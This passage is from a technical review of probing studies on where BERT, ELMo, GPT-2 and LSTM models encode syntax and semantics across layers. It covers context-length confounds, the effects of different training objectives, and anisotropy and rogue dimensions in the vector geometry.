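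Three of the tasks fit the sequence less neatly. The paper's abstract puts named entities after parsing, but their expected layer is low because many names can be classified with little context, and a large share are already classified correctly at layer 1. Scores then keep improving slowly in the higher layers, perhaps because some distinctions are finer, such as whether a name refers to a place or its government. For proto-roles and relation classification, the weights were close to equal and the scores rose gradually through almost the whole network. In general, syntax was concentrated in certain layers, while semantics was spread over most of them rather than stored at the top.

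ELMo doesn't show the sequence in the same way. Tenney and colleagues also trained weighted mixes of its three layers, and layer 1 received the largest weight for all eight tasks. The largest weight alone therefore doesn't support placing ELMo's syntax in layer 1 and its semantics in layer 2. The weights for coreference were only weakly concentrated, which fits the earlier edge-probing result that ELMo's features for this task are weak.

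### Following single sentences

The sequence describes averages, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues followed the cumulative probes' predictions through the 12-layer BERT for selected sentences. Since 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, they looked for sentences in which more than one label remained uncertain on average across the layers. These sentences show what can happen in ambiguous cases, but not how often.

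One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "toronto" is a baseball team. The probes for the lower layers label it as a place. According to the poster by Tenney and colleagues, the label changes to an organisation between layers 3 and 7, but by layer 2 or 3 the probes already identify Toronto as the one being "smoked". Here the probes identify the semantic role before the type of name, although semantic roles come late on average.

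Another sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". China Today is a television network, but the lower-case text does not mark it as a name. The part-of-speech tag for "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from a date to an organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes start to label China Today as the agent of "blacked out" only in layers 6 to 9. This is the usual order, but in a third sentence, about a television programme called "Today", the probes identify the title of a work by layer 4 and correct the part of speech only afterwards.

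Tenney and colleagues interpret such cases as BERT using high-level information to revise low-level decisions. The order of the changes fits that interpretation but doesn't show that one change caused another. Each layer's probe is also trained separately, so a new label at layer 5 could partly reflect a difference between probes.

### Span length and distance

If BERT needs more layers to combine distant words, coreference will appear in later layers than part of speech, even if depth doesn't depend on whether a task is syntactic or semantic. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) tested this in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, using the 12-layer BERT and all of the eight tasks except part of speech.

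They first confirmed the results of the pipeline study, then sorted the test examples by context length, which they defined as the distance from the first to the last word of the spans involved. For a named entity this is the length of the name, and for a dependency it covers both words and everything between them. The expected layer for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relation classification rose as they included longer examples. A task's expected layer can therefore change depending on which sentences are in the test set.

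Context length can reverse the order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples in the same length range, named entities had a higher expected layer than dependencies in every range. But when they compared entities with a context length of 3 to 5 to dependencies with a context length of 9 or more, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

The mix of short and long examples can reverse the order of two tasks, even when the network stays the same. Suppose that entities have an expected layer of 3 for short examples and 6 for long ones, while dependencies have 2 and 5. Entities are one layer higher in both groups. But if 90% of the entities are short, 90% of the dependencies are long, and each task's overall value is the average over its examples, entities get $0.9\cdot3+0.1\cdot6=3.3$ and dependencies get $0.1\cdot2+0.9\cdot5=4.7$, which puts dependencies higher.

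To remove this effect, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same distribution of lengths. Let $E(t,c)$ be the expected layer of task $t$ for examples of length $c$, and $p_1(c)$ the share of task 1's examples that have that length. The adjusted difference between the tasks is

$$\sum_c p_1(c)\,\big[E(t_2,c)-E(t_1,c)\big].$$

For one pair of tasks, this adjustment increased a negligible difference more than 50-fold, by 1.24 layers. For another, it reduced the difference by 86%, or 0.73 layers. It also reversed the order of some pairs. These effects are large for a network with only 12 contextual layers, where some tasks are less than a layer apart.

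By choosing the lengths separately for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. That is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, and many of the 196 require sets of examples that no ordinary corpus would contain, so the order of some pairs of tasks must be fairly stable. Still, the results support Peters and colleagues' view that the ranking reflects how much context each task needs, and they undermine the stronger reading that the network works through syntax first because semantics depends on it.

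### Easy and hard examples

In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) compared BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, with a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. They tested part of speech, dependency labels, named entities and coreference, and found the tasks in roughly the same order as in English. The largest mix weights were generally in layers 5 to 9 of 12, and came earlier in the multilingual model. This was also true for part of speech, so by this measure it belongs near the middle of these networks, well above the lowest layers, where it peaked in the biLMs.

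A task's position can also rest on very little evidence. Accuracy on named entities ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%, whereas accuracy on coreference ranged from 63.0% to 72.9%. When the total gain is about one point, small errors have large effects on the expected layer. For example, if the total gain is 1 point and the expected layer is 4, an accidental extra gain of 0.1 points at layer 12 would raise the expected layer to 4.7.

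De Vries and colleagues then examined part of speech more closely, using a separate probe for each of the 13 layers in both models. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were correct. The remaining 1,720 words showed several patterns:

- Classes with a small, fixed membership, such as determiners and pronouns, improved for about six layers and then mostly stayed level.
- Nouns reached a high score early, while verbs kept improving for longer.
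- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers, where the probes also confused nouns with adjectives more often.

A peak for "part of speech" is the sum of these different curves. Some words don't follow a steady progression. In one Dutch sentence, the probes tagged the conjunction "maar" ("but") correctly at the lowest and highest layers of both models, but tagged it as an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 of BERTje and at layers 3 to 7 of the multilingual model. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the networks discard some information to make room for new information, and recommend combining layers instead of choosing the best one.

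Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested the effect of difficulty directly. They divided part-of-speech examples into words with their most frequent tag and words with a less frequent one. If "play" is usually a noun in the data, for example, the "play" in "They play tomorrow" belongs to the second group, and a probe needs context to tag it correctly. They also compared predicting the position of a word's parent in the dependency tree with predicting that of its grandparent. They expected the harder task in each pair to appear in higher layers.

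Their measure looks for the layer where information first becomes available. It compares a probe that receives layers $j$ and $j-1$ together with a probe that receives only layer $j-1$:

$$\text{local gain}_j=\mathrm{Acc}\big([\mathbf h_j;\mathbf h_{j-1}]\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(\mathbf h_{j-1}\big).$$

Because the first probe keeps layer $j-1$, information lost between the layers doesn't hide what layer $j$ adds. Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the measure to separate 12-layer BERT models for seven languages. The table gives the average position of the best layer and of the layer with the largest local gain.

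| Examples | Best single layer | Layer with the largest local gain |
|---|---|---|
| Word has its most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Word has a less frequent tag | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Position of the parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Position of the grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Words with a less frequent tag come later than words with their most frequent tag in all seven languages if depth is measured by the best single layer. If it is measured by the largest local gain, they come earlier in four languages and at the same layer in the other three. A likely explanation is that these words need context, and layer 1 is the first to provide any. Words with their most frequent tag gain less from context because layer 0 is already accurate for them. The layers of largest gain are practically the same for parents and grandparents, although Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude from their results as a whole that the expected order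 holds for this pair.

On average, the first three layers account for about three quarters of the total local gain on both groups of tags. Later layers can still have the highest accuracy because small improvements accumulate. The best layer also varies a great deal between languages. For less frequent tags, it was layer 4 in the Finnish model and layer 11 in the German one. These models were trained separately, so the difference could come from the training as much as from the language.

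### The order in newer models

The coarse order has held up better than the detailed one. Part of speech comes before coreference in all three families of biLM, in both sizes of BERT, and in the Dutch and multilingual models. But this contrast can't show that the order depends on the distinction between grammar and meaning, because no selection of examples can match the two tasks for context length. Under Slobodkin and colleagues' definition, that length is always zero for a part-of-speech tag and always above zero for coreference between two expressions.

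*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* found that the layers encoding linguistic knowledge also differ between models, even among close relatives of BERT. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites two further reasons to doubt that a task can be placed at a particular depth. Niu and colleagues (2022) showed that reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. He and colleagues (2024) found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers, and their distribution varied with sentence complexity.

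Evidence from newer and larger models covers mainly the lower end of the sequence. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. They tested two properties of individual words, the lemma (the dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and the inflection (the grammatical form, which "walked" and "jumped" share).

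Linear probes recovered lemmas best in the first few layers, usually with 80% to 100% accuracy, and less well in higher layers. The decline ranged from slight in Pythia, a decoder with 6.9 billion parameters, to a fall from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. A small non-linear probe lost less accuracy, so the upper layers still contain some of this information in a form that a linear probe can't recover. In English, linear probes identified inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer, and the non-linear probe was no better.

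These patterns appeared in old and new models, and in versions with and without further training to follow instructions. They support the early finding that the lowest layers are closest to the word itself, but not the idea of a separate region for simple grammar, because inflection has no clear peak. Part-of-speech scores in the biLMs were similarly flat.

However, the contrast between lemmas and inflection may be partly due to the probes. There are thousands of lemmas, many of them rare, but only a few types of inflection, so lemmas are much harder for a linear probe to classify even if a layer encodes both equally well. Li and Subramani found that rare words were consistently the hardest to classify.

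Their study doesn't include dependencies, semantic roles or coreference, so it can't confirm or refute the rest of the pipeline sequence in current decoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff's work on ten Transformers also concerned properties of single words, whereas the sequence in BERT was largely about relations between words.

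## What different training objectives put into the layers

Most of the networks in these comparisons of depth were trained to predict words, so the order of information across layers that they share doesn't show whether word prediction is responsible for it. If a network trained only to predict words has more recoverable grammar than an untrained network, word prediction is sufficient to add grammatical information. Showing that word prediction is special requires comparing it with other kinds of training, to see whether it makes more grammar recoverable or arranges the information differently.

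### Height in the tree and depth in the network

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*, probed four LSTM networks, each trained on a different task: dependency parsing, semantic role labeling, English-to-German translation, or word prediction in both directions. Each network had four contextual layers. For every word, a probe with one small hidden layer predicted the part of speech and the types of the three phrases above the word in the constituent tree, called its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. In "The critic from Boston praised the play", the parent of "Boston" is a noun phrase containing only that word, its grandparent is the prepositional phrase "from Boston", and its great-grandparent is the noun phrase "the critic from Boston".

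All four labels are syntactic and each applies to a single word, so they are easier to compare with each other than part of speech and coreference are. They differ mainly in how much of the sentence they describe. The table gives the best layer for each label, with its accuracy in brackets.

| Training task | Part of speech | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | Layer 0 (99.9) | Layer 3 (93.8) | Layer 4 (82.5) | Layer 4 (71.8) |
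| Semantic roles | Layer 1 (90.6) | Layer 2 (88.9) | Layer 3 (75.5) | Layer 3 (64.5) |
| Translation | Layer 1 (92.7) | Layer 3 (90.9) | Layer 4 (77.8) | Layer 4 (67.5) |
| Word prediction | Layer 2 (93.6) | Layer 2 (92.3) | Layer 2 (78.6) | Layer 2 (64.2) |
| None (each word's most frequent label) | 88.0 | 81.9 | 54.2 | 45.1 |

The parser's input includes the correct part of speech, which explains the 99.9% at layer 0. Otherwise, the labels that describe larger phrases peak at higher layers in the parser, the role labeler and the translation encoder. In the language model, all four labels peak at layer 2, so by this measure it is an exception to the match that the paper's abstract reports "in every case".

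The language model does show the order in how quickly accuracy rises. Layer 1 provides 65% of the total improvement from layer 0 to layer 2 for part of speech, 54% for the parent, 39% for the grandparent and 21% for the great-grandparent. As with BERT, whether a network has an order depends partly on how one measures it.

Layered syntax is not unique to word prediction, since the networks trained on parsing, role labeling and translation have a clearer order. Parsing and role labeling supply grammatical labels during training, but translation does not. The language model also trains without grammatical labels, yet it comes within 2.4 points of the parser on all three phrase labels when both networks are probed at layer 2. Above that layer, the parser keeps improving on the two higher labels, while the language model gets worse.

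Blevins and colleagues also tested whether the probe could tell from two words' vectors if a dependency links them. Half of the pairs were linked, so guessing scores 50%. With the language model's vectors, accuracy rose from 62% at layer 0 to 80% at layer 3, then fell to 73% at layer 4. With the translation encoder's vectors, accuracy peaked at 73% at layer 1, earlier than it did for large phrases, and stayed at 63% in the layers above.

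The four networks also differ in size, design and training text, and Blevins and colleagues warn against comparing their absolute scores. The study did not include an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the order comes from the LSTM architecture.

### Four objectives on the same text

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, controlled for the text and the architecture. They trained two-layer LSTMs on word prediction, translation, autoencoding (copying the input) and skip-thought (generating a neighbouring sentence). The training data was up to 5 million English sentences with German translations. They also trained the networks that don't need translations on up to 63 million sentences.

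Their probe, again with one hidden layer, predicted parts of speech and supertags. A supertag describes what a word can combine with. In "She praised the play", for example, the supertag of "praised" indicates that it needs a noun phrase on each side to form a sentence. There are 1,327 supertags, compared with 45 parts of speech. A sentence's supertags largely determine its syntax tree.

Zhang and Bowman also varied the number of labelled sentences used to train the probe. The table gives each network's accuracy at its best contextual layer after training on 5 million sentences. If a network had versions with and without attention, the table shows the better one.

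| Training task | Part of speech, all labelled data | Part of speech, 1% of it | Supertags, all labelled data | Supertags, 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, both directions | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Word prediction, left to right only | 94.7 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Autoencoding | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
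| None (untrained network) | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| None (each word's most frequent tag) | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |

The biLM scores highest in every column, and it does better after training on 1 million sentences than the translation encoder does after 5 million. But with all the labelled data, it leads the translation encoder by only about half a point, which is weak support for the paper's title.

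For these tasks, the direction in which a network reads matters much more than whether it learned to predict or to translate. A language model that reads only from left to right scores eight points below the translation encoder on supertags, and even slightly below the untrained network. Its vectors contain no information about the words to the right, and a supertag often depends on those words.

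Training doesn't always help. With all the labelled data, the autoencoder does worse than the untrained network on both tasks. A network can learn to copy words without learning how they fit together, but using the context helps it predict or translate them. Zhang and Bowman suggest that the biLM may also do well because it makes a prediction at every word, and the tagging tasks require a label for every word. If so, some of its lead may come from the choice of tests.

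### What comes without training

The untrained network scores 93.7% for part of speech even though all its weights are random. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to its vectors retaining information about nearby words in scrambled form, so that a probe with enough labelled examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. When they reduced the labelled data to 1%, the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% for choosing each word's most frequent tag, while the biLM lost less than three points.

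They tested this explanation by training probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. This weakens Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection that a trained network may succeed on syntax merely because its vectors make neighbouring words easier to read out. However, the test covered only about 1,000 words of medium frequency. It excluded the most common words, such as "the" and "of", which are often the most useful neighbours for identifying a part of speech.

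The ranking of the layers also depends partly on the architecture, because a lower layer can be better for part of speech even before training. In one untrained network, layer 1 scored 93.7% for part of speech and layer 2 scored 90.5%, and layer 1 also led on supertags. In the biLMs, the ranking depended on how much labelled data the probe was trained on. Layer 2 led by 0.2 to 0.4 points with all the data, and layer 1 led by 0.3 to 0.5 points with 1% of it. ELMo's half-point difference between the same two layers is no larger than the largest of these leads.

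In untrained LSTMs with up to four layers, lower layers retained relatively more about adjacent words, and higher layers relatively more about distant ones. Stacking LSTM layers thus widens the effective context even when the weights are random. If tasks appear across the layers in order of how much context they need, as Peters and colleagues proposed, an LSTM has some tendency towards that order before training. Training determines how much usable grammar the layers contain, but it may not be the only source of their order.

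### Twelve objectives on a small corpus

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, compared the widest range of objectives. They trained ELMo's original architecture twelve times on text from the Penn Treebank, which has about 50,000 sentences. One network learned to predict words, and the other eleven learned from annotations, including parts of speech, supertags, phrase labels and dependencies. Liu and colleagues then used a linear probe to test each layer on nine tasks, ranging from part of speech and named entities to coreference, mostly with datasets other than the Treebank.

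The table gives average scores over the nine tasks for some of the networks. The last row is the ELMo model trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark. GloVe vectors averaged 60.55.

| Training | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Scalar mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 66.53 | 65.91 | 65.82 | 66.49 |
| Naming dependencies | 56.15 | 64.41 | 63.60 | 66.07 |
| Supertags | 56.70 | 64.45 | 63.71 | 66.06 |
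| Part of speech | 56.21 | 63.86 | 64.15 | 65.13 |
| Finding the parts joined by "and" or "or" | 50.24 | 49.93 | 48.42 | 56.92 |
| None (untrained) | 52.14 | 39.26 | 39.39 | 54.42 |
| Word prediction, billion-word corpus | 64.40 | 79.05 | 77.72 | 78.90 |

Among the networks trained on the Penn Treebank, the biLM has the highest average, but with a scalar mix it leads the best supervised network by only 0.4 points. It does best on named entities and the meanings of prepositions, but at least one supervised network does better on most of the other tasks, including all the syntactic ones. For example, a network trained to name dependencies in the Penn Treebank reached 91.0% with a scalar mix when naming them in a different corpus, compared with 85.9% for the biLM. Networks trained on supertags or phrase labels also did better than the biLM on this task. Word prediction is therefore a good general-purpose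 objective, but with the same amount of text it doesn't teach a given kind of syntax better than related annotations do.

Language modeling has the practical advantage of needing no annotations, so the supply of training text is almost unlimited. Training on the billion-word corpus raised layer 1's score from 65.91 to 79.05, far above any of the supervised networks. But a network trained on the Penn Treebank to find which words a dependency links still did better at that task, scoring 91.7% compared with 86.6% for the billion-word ELMo.

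The most surprising result in the table is that the small biLM scores higher at layer 0 (66.53) than at either of its contextual layers. Liu and colleagues infer that a language model's vectors first become useful by encoding information about the words themselves. Taken at face value, the scores mean that a model trained on word prediction needs much more than 50,000 sentences before its contextual layers add anything on these tasks.

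There are reasons to doubt the layer 0 score, however. It is higher than the layer 0 score of the billion-word ELMo, which has the same design and learned from about 600 times as many sentences. On semantic tags, layer 0 of the small biLM reaches 90.2%, compared with 84.0% for layer 0 of the billion-word model. Choosing each word's most frequent semantic tag scored only 82.0% in Belinkov and colleagues' study, and a context-free vector should not be able to do much better than that.

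*Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (2018) points out that the meaning of "for" depends on what follows it, as in "I rode the bus for 5 dollars" and "for 5 minutes". Layer 0 vectors should be context-free, so the vector for "for" should be the same in both. But on one of the two preposition tasks, the small biLM's layer 0 reaches 67%, while every other layer 0 that Liu and colleagues tested scores between 47% and 55%. This suggests that the small biLM's layer 0 vectors did contain context, perhaps because of an error in extracting or labelling them. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the anomaly.

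The conclusion about the amount of text depends on the small biLM's true score at layer 0. The eleven supervised networks average between 50 and 57 at that layer. If the small biLM's true score were in that range, its contextual layers, at about 65.9, would have added around ten points even on this small corpus. A safer comparison is with layer 0 of the billion-word ELMo, which scores 64.40. The small biLM's contextual layers are only slightly more useful than these good context-free vectors from a much larger corpus, so most of the benefit of context did require more text.

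Learning syntax may not take an enormous amount of training data. Zhang and Bowman's biLM came within about 0.6 points of its best scores on both tagging tasks after training on 1 million sentences, though they used a more powerful probe and different tasks.

Liu and colleagues' scores for an untrained ELMo seem to contradict Zhang and Bowman's results. Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM was only three points behind a trained biLM on part of speech, whereas the contextual layers of the untrained ELMo average 39, below its own layer 0 and 40 points below the trained ELMo's first layer. On named entities, both contextual layers score zero. The likeliest explanation is that Zhang and Bowman's probe has a hidden layer, which can decode a scrambled record of neighbouring words, while a linear classifier like Liu and colleagues' mostly can't. The random encoders in the edge-probing and structural-probe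 studies also kept ELMo's trained layer 0, but Liu and colleagues randomised even the character network. How much training appears to add depends heavily on the probe and on which weights the experimenter randomises, although trained ELMo-style networks do better than untrained ones in all these studies.

### The upper layers and the training task

Peters and colleagues had claimed that the topmost layers specialise in predicting words, but they hadn't measured this directly. Liu and colleagues measured it by using word prediction as a probing task. They froze the three ELMo-style networks (a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM and a six-layer Transformer), trained a new softmax on each layer to predict the next and previous words, and measured its perplexity.

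In the LSTMs, prediction generally improved with each layer, although layers 1 and 2 of the deeper network were about equal. The Transformer's top layer was also best for prediction, but its intermediate layers followed no steady trend. Layers that were better for prediction tended to be worse for the linguistic tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed-size vector that holds more information for one task has less room for other information.

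Liu and colleagues compared ELMo's two contextual layers on 21 linguistic datasets, and layer 1 scored higher on all but one. The exception was identifying the role that a preposition expresses, where layer 2 led by 1.3 points. Layer 1 was better even on several semantic tasks. It scored 93.3% at labeling semantic dependencies, compared with 90.2% for layer 2, and led by 2.9 points on coreference. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that lower layers encode syntax and upper layers encode semantics. Liu and colleagues think the upper layers probably contain some semantic information only because it happens to be useful for predicting words.

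Supervised networks specialise too, often more drastically. In Blevins and colleagues' role labeler, accuracy on part of speech falls from 90.6% at layer 1 to 53.9% at layer 4, which is 34 points below the score for choosing each word's most frequent tag. The language model's accuracy falls only two points from its peak, to 91.7%, plausibly because part of speech remains useful for predicting a word right up to the output, whereas a role labeler can discard it once the roles are clear. Word prediction may therefore be unusually good at keeping many kinds of information available at once, because almost anything about a sentence can help to predict its words.

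### The order of learning

A layered network might also learn simple properties first and complex ones later. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, followed a two-layer, left-to-right LSTM through 50 passes over Wikipedia sentences totaling 227 million tokens. They first trained ordinary probes at successive stages, but the probes' accuracy hardly changed while the language model kept improving. They concluded that probes are unsuitable for studying how a network learns.

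An alternative method compared the language model's vectors with those of separate LSTMs trained to predict the next word's part of speech, semantic tag, or topic (which of 100 Wikipedia articles the text came from). The reasoning was that if the language model encodes parts of speech, its vectors should resemble those of a network trained to predict them.

The comparison starts by running both networks over the same words and storing the vectors in two matrices, with one column per word. It then drops the directions in which each set of vectors varies least, keeping 99% of the variance. With $A'$ and $B'$ for the reduced matrices, the last step looks for the weightings $\mathbf w$ and $\mathbf v$ that make the two sets correlate most strongly:

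$$\rho=\max_{\mathbf w,\mathbf v}\frac{\langle \mathbf w^{\top}A',\ \mathbf v^{\top}B'\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf w^{\top}A'\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf v^{\top}B'\rVert}.$$

The procedure repeats this for further directions. The result doesn't depend on which individual numbers in a vector hold the information, so the procedure can compare networks that arrange the information differently. In theory the score runs from 0 to 1, but two language models that differed only in their random starting weights scored at most about 0.64.

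In the contextual layers, similarity was highest for coarse parts of speech, lower for semantic tags and lowest for topic. Similarity to the part-of-speech network stabilised early, while similarity to the topic network was the slowest to settle and kept rising. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the language model learns parts of speech before topic, possibly because it only gradually learns to retain words from farther back.

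The evidence about topic is weak, though. The topic network identified the right article only 36% of the time, so it was a poor standard for comparison. The language model's vectors also resembled those of a network trained on randomly shuffled topics more than those of the network trained on real topics. The rising similarity is consistent with the language model learning about topic, but it doesn't show that the model had learned much.

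Layer 1 reached its final form slightly later than layer 2, whereas an earlier study of a five-layer LSTM had found that lower layers settle first. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their larger training set explains the difference, since their network had already learned a great deal by the first measurement. They took that measurement after a full pass through the text, which has more than 200 times as many words as the Penn Treebank. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the earliest stage of training, when a network first learns to use context.

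## The geometry of the layers

Nearly all the comparisons of layers so far depend on labels that a probe, or a second network, learned to predict. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences at each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, without training a classifier. A post for the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the question with the word "mouse". A network might have only two vectors for it, one for the rodent and one for the computer device, or a different vector in every sentence.

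### Three measures and a correction

Ethayarajh took sentences from five years of SemEval tasks on textual similarity because many words in that data occur in several sentences. The study kept only words with at least five contexts. The versions of BERT and GPT-2 it used had 12 contextual layers each.

The main measure is self-similarity, which is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. If the word $w$ occurs $n$ times and $\mathbf h_{i,j}$ is the vector of occurrence $i$ at layer $j$, then

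$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_j(w)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i}\cos(\mathbf h_{i,j},\mathbf h_{k,j}).$$

If the vectors for three occurrences of "play" have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the word's self-similarity is their average, 0.7. At ELMo's layer 0, which ignores context, self-similarity is always 1.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the words of one sentence with the average of their vectors. With $i$ now running over the $n$ words of a sentence $s$,

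$$\mathrm{IntraSim}_j(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\cos(\bar{\mathbf h}_j,\mathbf h_{i,j}),\qquad \bar{\mathbf h}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbf h_{i,j}.$$

If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, context moves the representations of all the words in a sentence towards one point. If both are low, each word's representation changes with its context but stays distinct from those of its neighbours.

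Maximum explainable variance is supposed to show how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual vectors. The calculation stacks the vectors of all occurrences into a matrix and finds its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The measure is the share that belongs to the largest:

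$$\mathrm{MEV}_j(w)=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

All three measures need a correction for anisotropy, the tendency of even unrelated words to have similar vectors. For the two cosine measures, the baseline $b_j$ is the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer. For maximum explainable variance, it is the same ratio calculated on a random sample of words. Ethayarajh subtracts the baseline from the raw score:

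$$\mathrm{SelfSim}^*_j(w)=\mathrm{SelfSim}_j(w)-b_j.$$

Suppose a word has a raw self-similarity of 0.95. If the average similarity between random words is 0, the corrected value is 0.95, and context barely changes the word's representation. If that average is 0.99, the corrected value is −0.04. The word's representations in different contexts are then less similar to one another than those of random words, so context changes them a great deal.

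However, subtraction limits the corrected value to at most $1-b_j$, because a raw cosine can't exceed 1. At a layer where random words have an average cosine of 0.9, a word with exactly the same vector in every sentence would get a corrected self-similarity of only 0.1. Dividing the result by $1-b_j$ would make the maximum 1 at every layer. Without that step, a low value in a very anisotropic layer is weak evidence of contextualisation.

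### Changes with depth

The average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words was about 0 at ELMo's layer 0. The average was above 0 in every contextual layer of the three networks, and it was generally higher in the upper layers. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until the vectors of any two words pointed in almost the same direction at the last layer. BERT was a partial exception because its average was higher at the second-to-last layer than at the last.

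Corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three networks, and Ethayarajh concludes that upper layers are more context-specific. He compares this with the greater task-specificity of upper layers in LSTMs, and reasons that a network needs context-specific vectors to predict the next word accurately. GPT-2's corrected self-similarity was close to 0 at the last layer, which made its vectors appear the most context-specific. But the baseline there was near 1, so no word could have scored much above 0, even if its vector were the same in every context.

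In ELMo, the words of a sentence became more similar to each other in the upper layers. In BERT they mostly became less similar, though their similarity stayed above the baseline. In GPT-2 their similarity was about the same as the baseline at most layers. Ethayarajh considers BERT's contextualisation more nuanced than ELMo's, since two words don't have similar meanings just because they share a sentence.

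The baseline for this measure is too low, though. It is an average over pairs of words, whereas intra-sentence similarity compares each word with a mean that already includes the word. For $n$ vectors of equal length with an average pairwise cosine of $c$, the measure works out as

$$\mathrm{IntraSim}=\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{n}}.$$

Ten unrelated words, with $c=0$, would therefore score 0.32, not 0. This effect could account for some or all of the corrected scores of ELMo and BERT, which were above 0.20 at all but one layer. With $c=0.6$, as in much of GPT-2, ten random words would score 0.80, which is 0.20 above the baseline. GPT-2's sentences scored no higher than the baseline, so by this calculation their words were less alike than random words. That would be strange, and it suggests that GPT-2's vectors differ greatly in length.

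### A few dominant dimensions

A cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the vectors, so it is possible to find out which numbers make unrelated words look similar:

$$\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated the average size of each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They tested GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all Transformers with 12 contextual layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The table shows one very anisotropic layer from each model.

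| Network and layer | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

At most three of the 768 dimensions in each vector account for nearly all the similarity between unrelated tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average close to 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.77. Two vectors that both have 180 in that dimension would have a cosine of about 0.99 even if their other 767 values were unrelated. Ethayarajh described the vectors of an anisotropic layer as occupying a narrow cone. On this evidence, the cone is narrow because of a few dimensions, and the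 vectors seem to be distributed quite differently in the rest.

Because the rogue dimensions vary, they can change how cosines rank, whereas a large constant would raise all cosines equally and leave their ranking almost intact. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest rogue dimension from BERT's layer 11 and recalculated the cosines, which then explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones. At layer 0, the figure was 99.9%. A plot of cosine similarity by layer can therefore reflect the whole vector at the lowest layers but only a handful of dimensions near the top.

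These numbers depend mainly on full stops and on the first position of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two different inputs had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. The effect of first position may explain the strange result for GPT-2's sentences. If the first word's vector is much longer than the others, it dominates the sentence average, and intra-sentence similarity mostly measures how close the other words are to the first.

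Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five largest dimensions. Three things changed:

- The average cosine of random tokens was never above 0.25 at any layer of the four networks.
- Self-similarity was consistently high at every layer, including those of GPT-2 and XLNet where a word had seemed no more similar to itself than to random words.
- Intra-sentence similarity rose steadily with depth in all four networks.

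The contrast between BERT and GPT-2 thus depends on a few dimensions. Without them, both networks show the pattern that Ethayarajh found only in ELMo, in which the vectors of words in the same sentence converge. The claim that vectors near the top are almost entirely context-specific also fails for these networks, since a word's identity remains easy to recognise there. This study did not include ELMo, so it provides no such check on the ELMo results.

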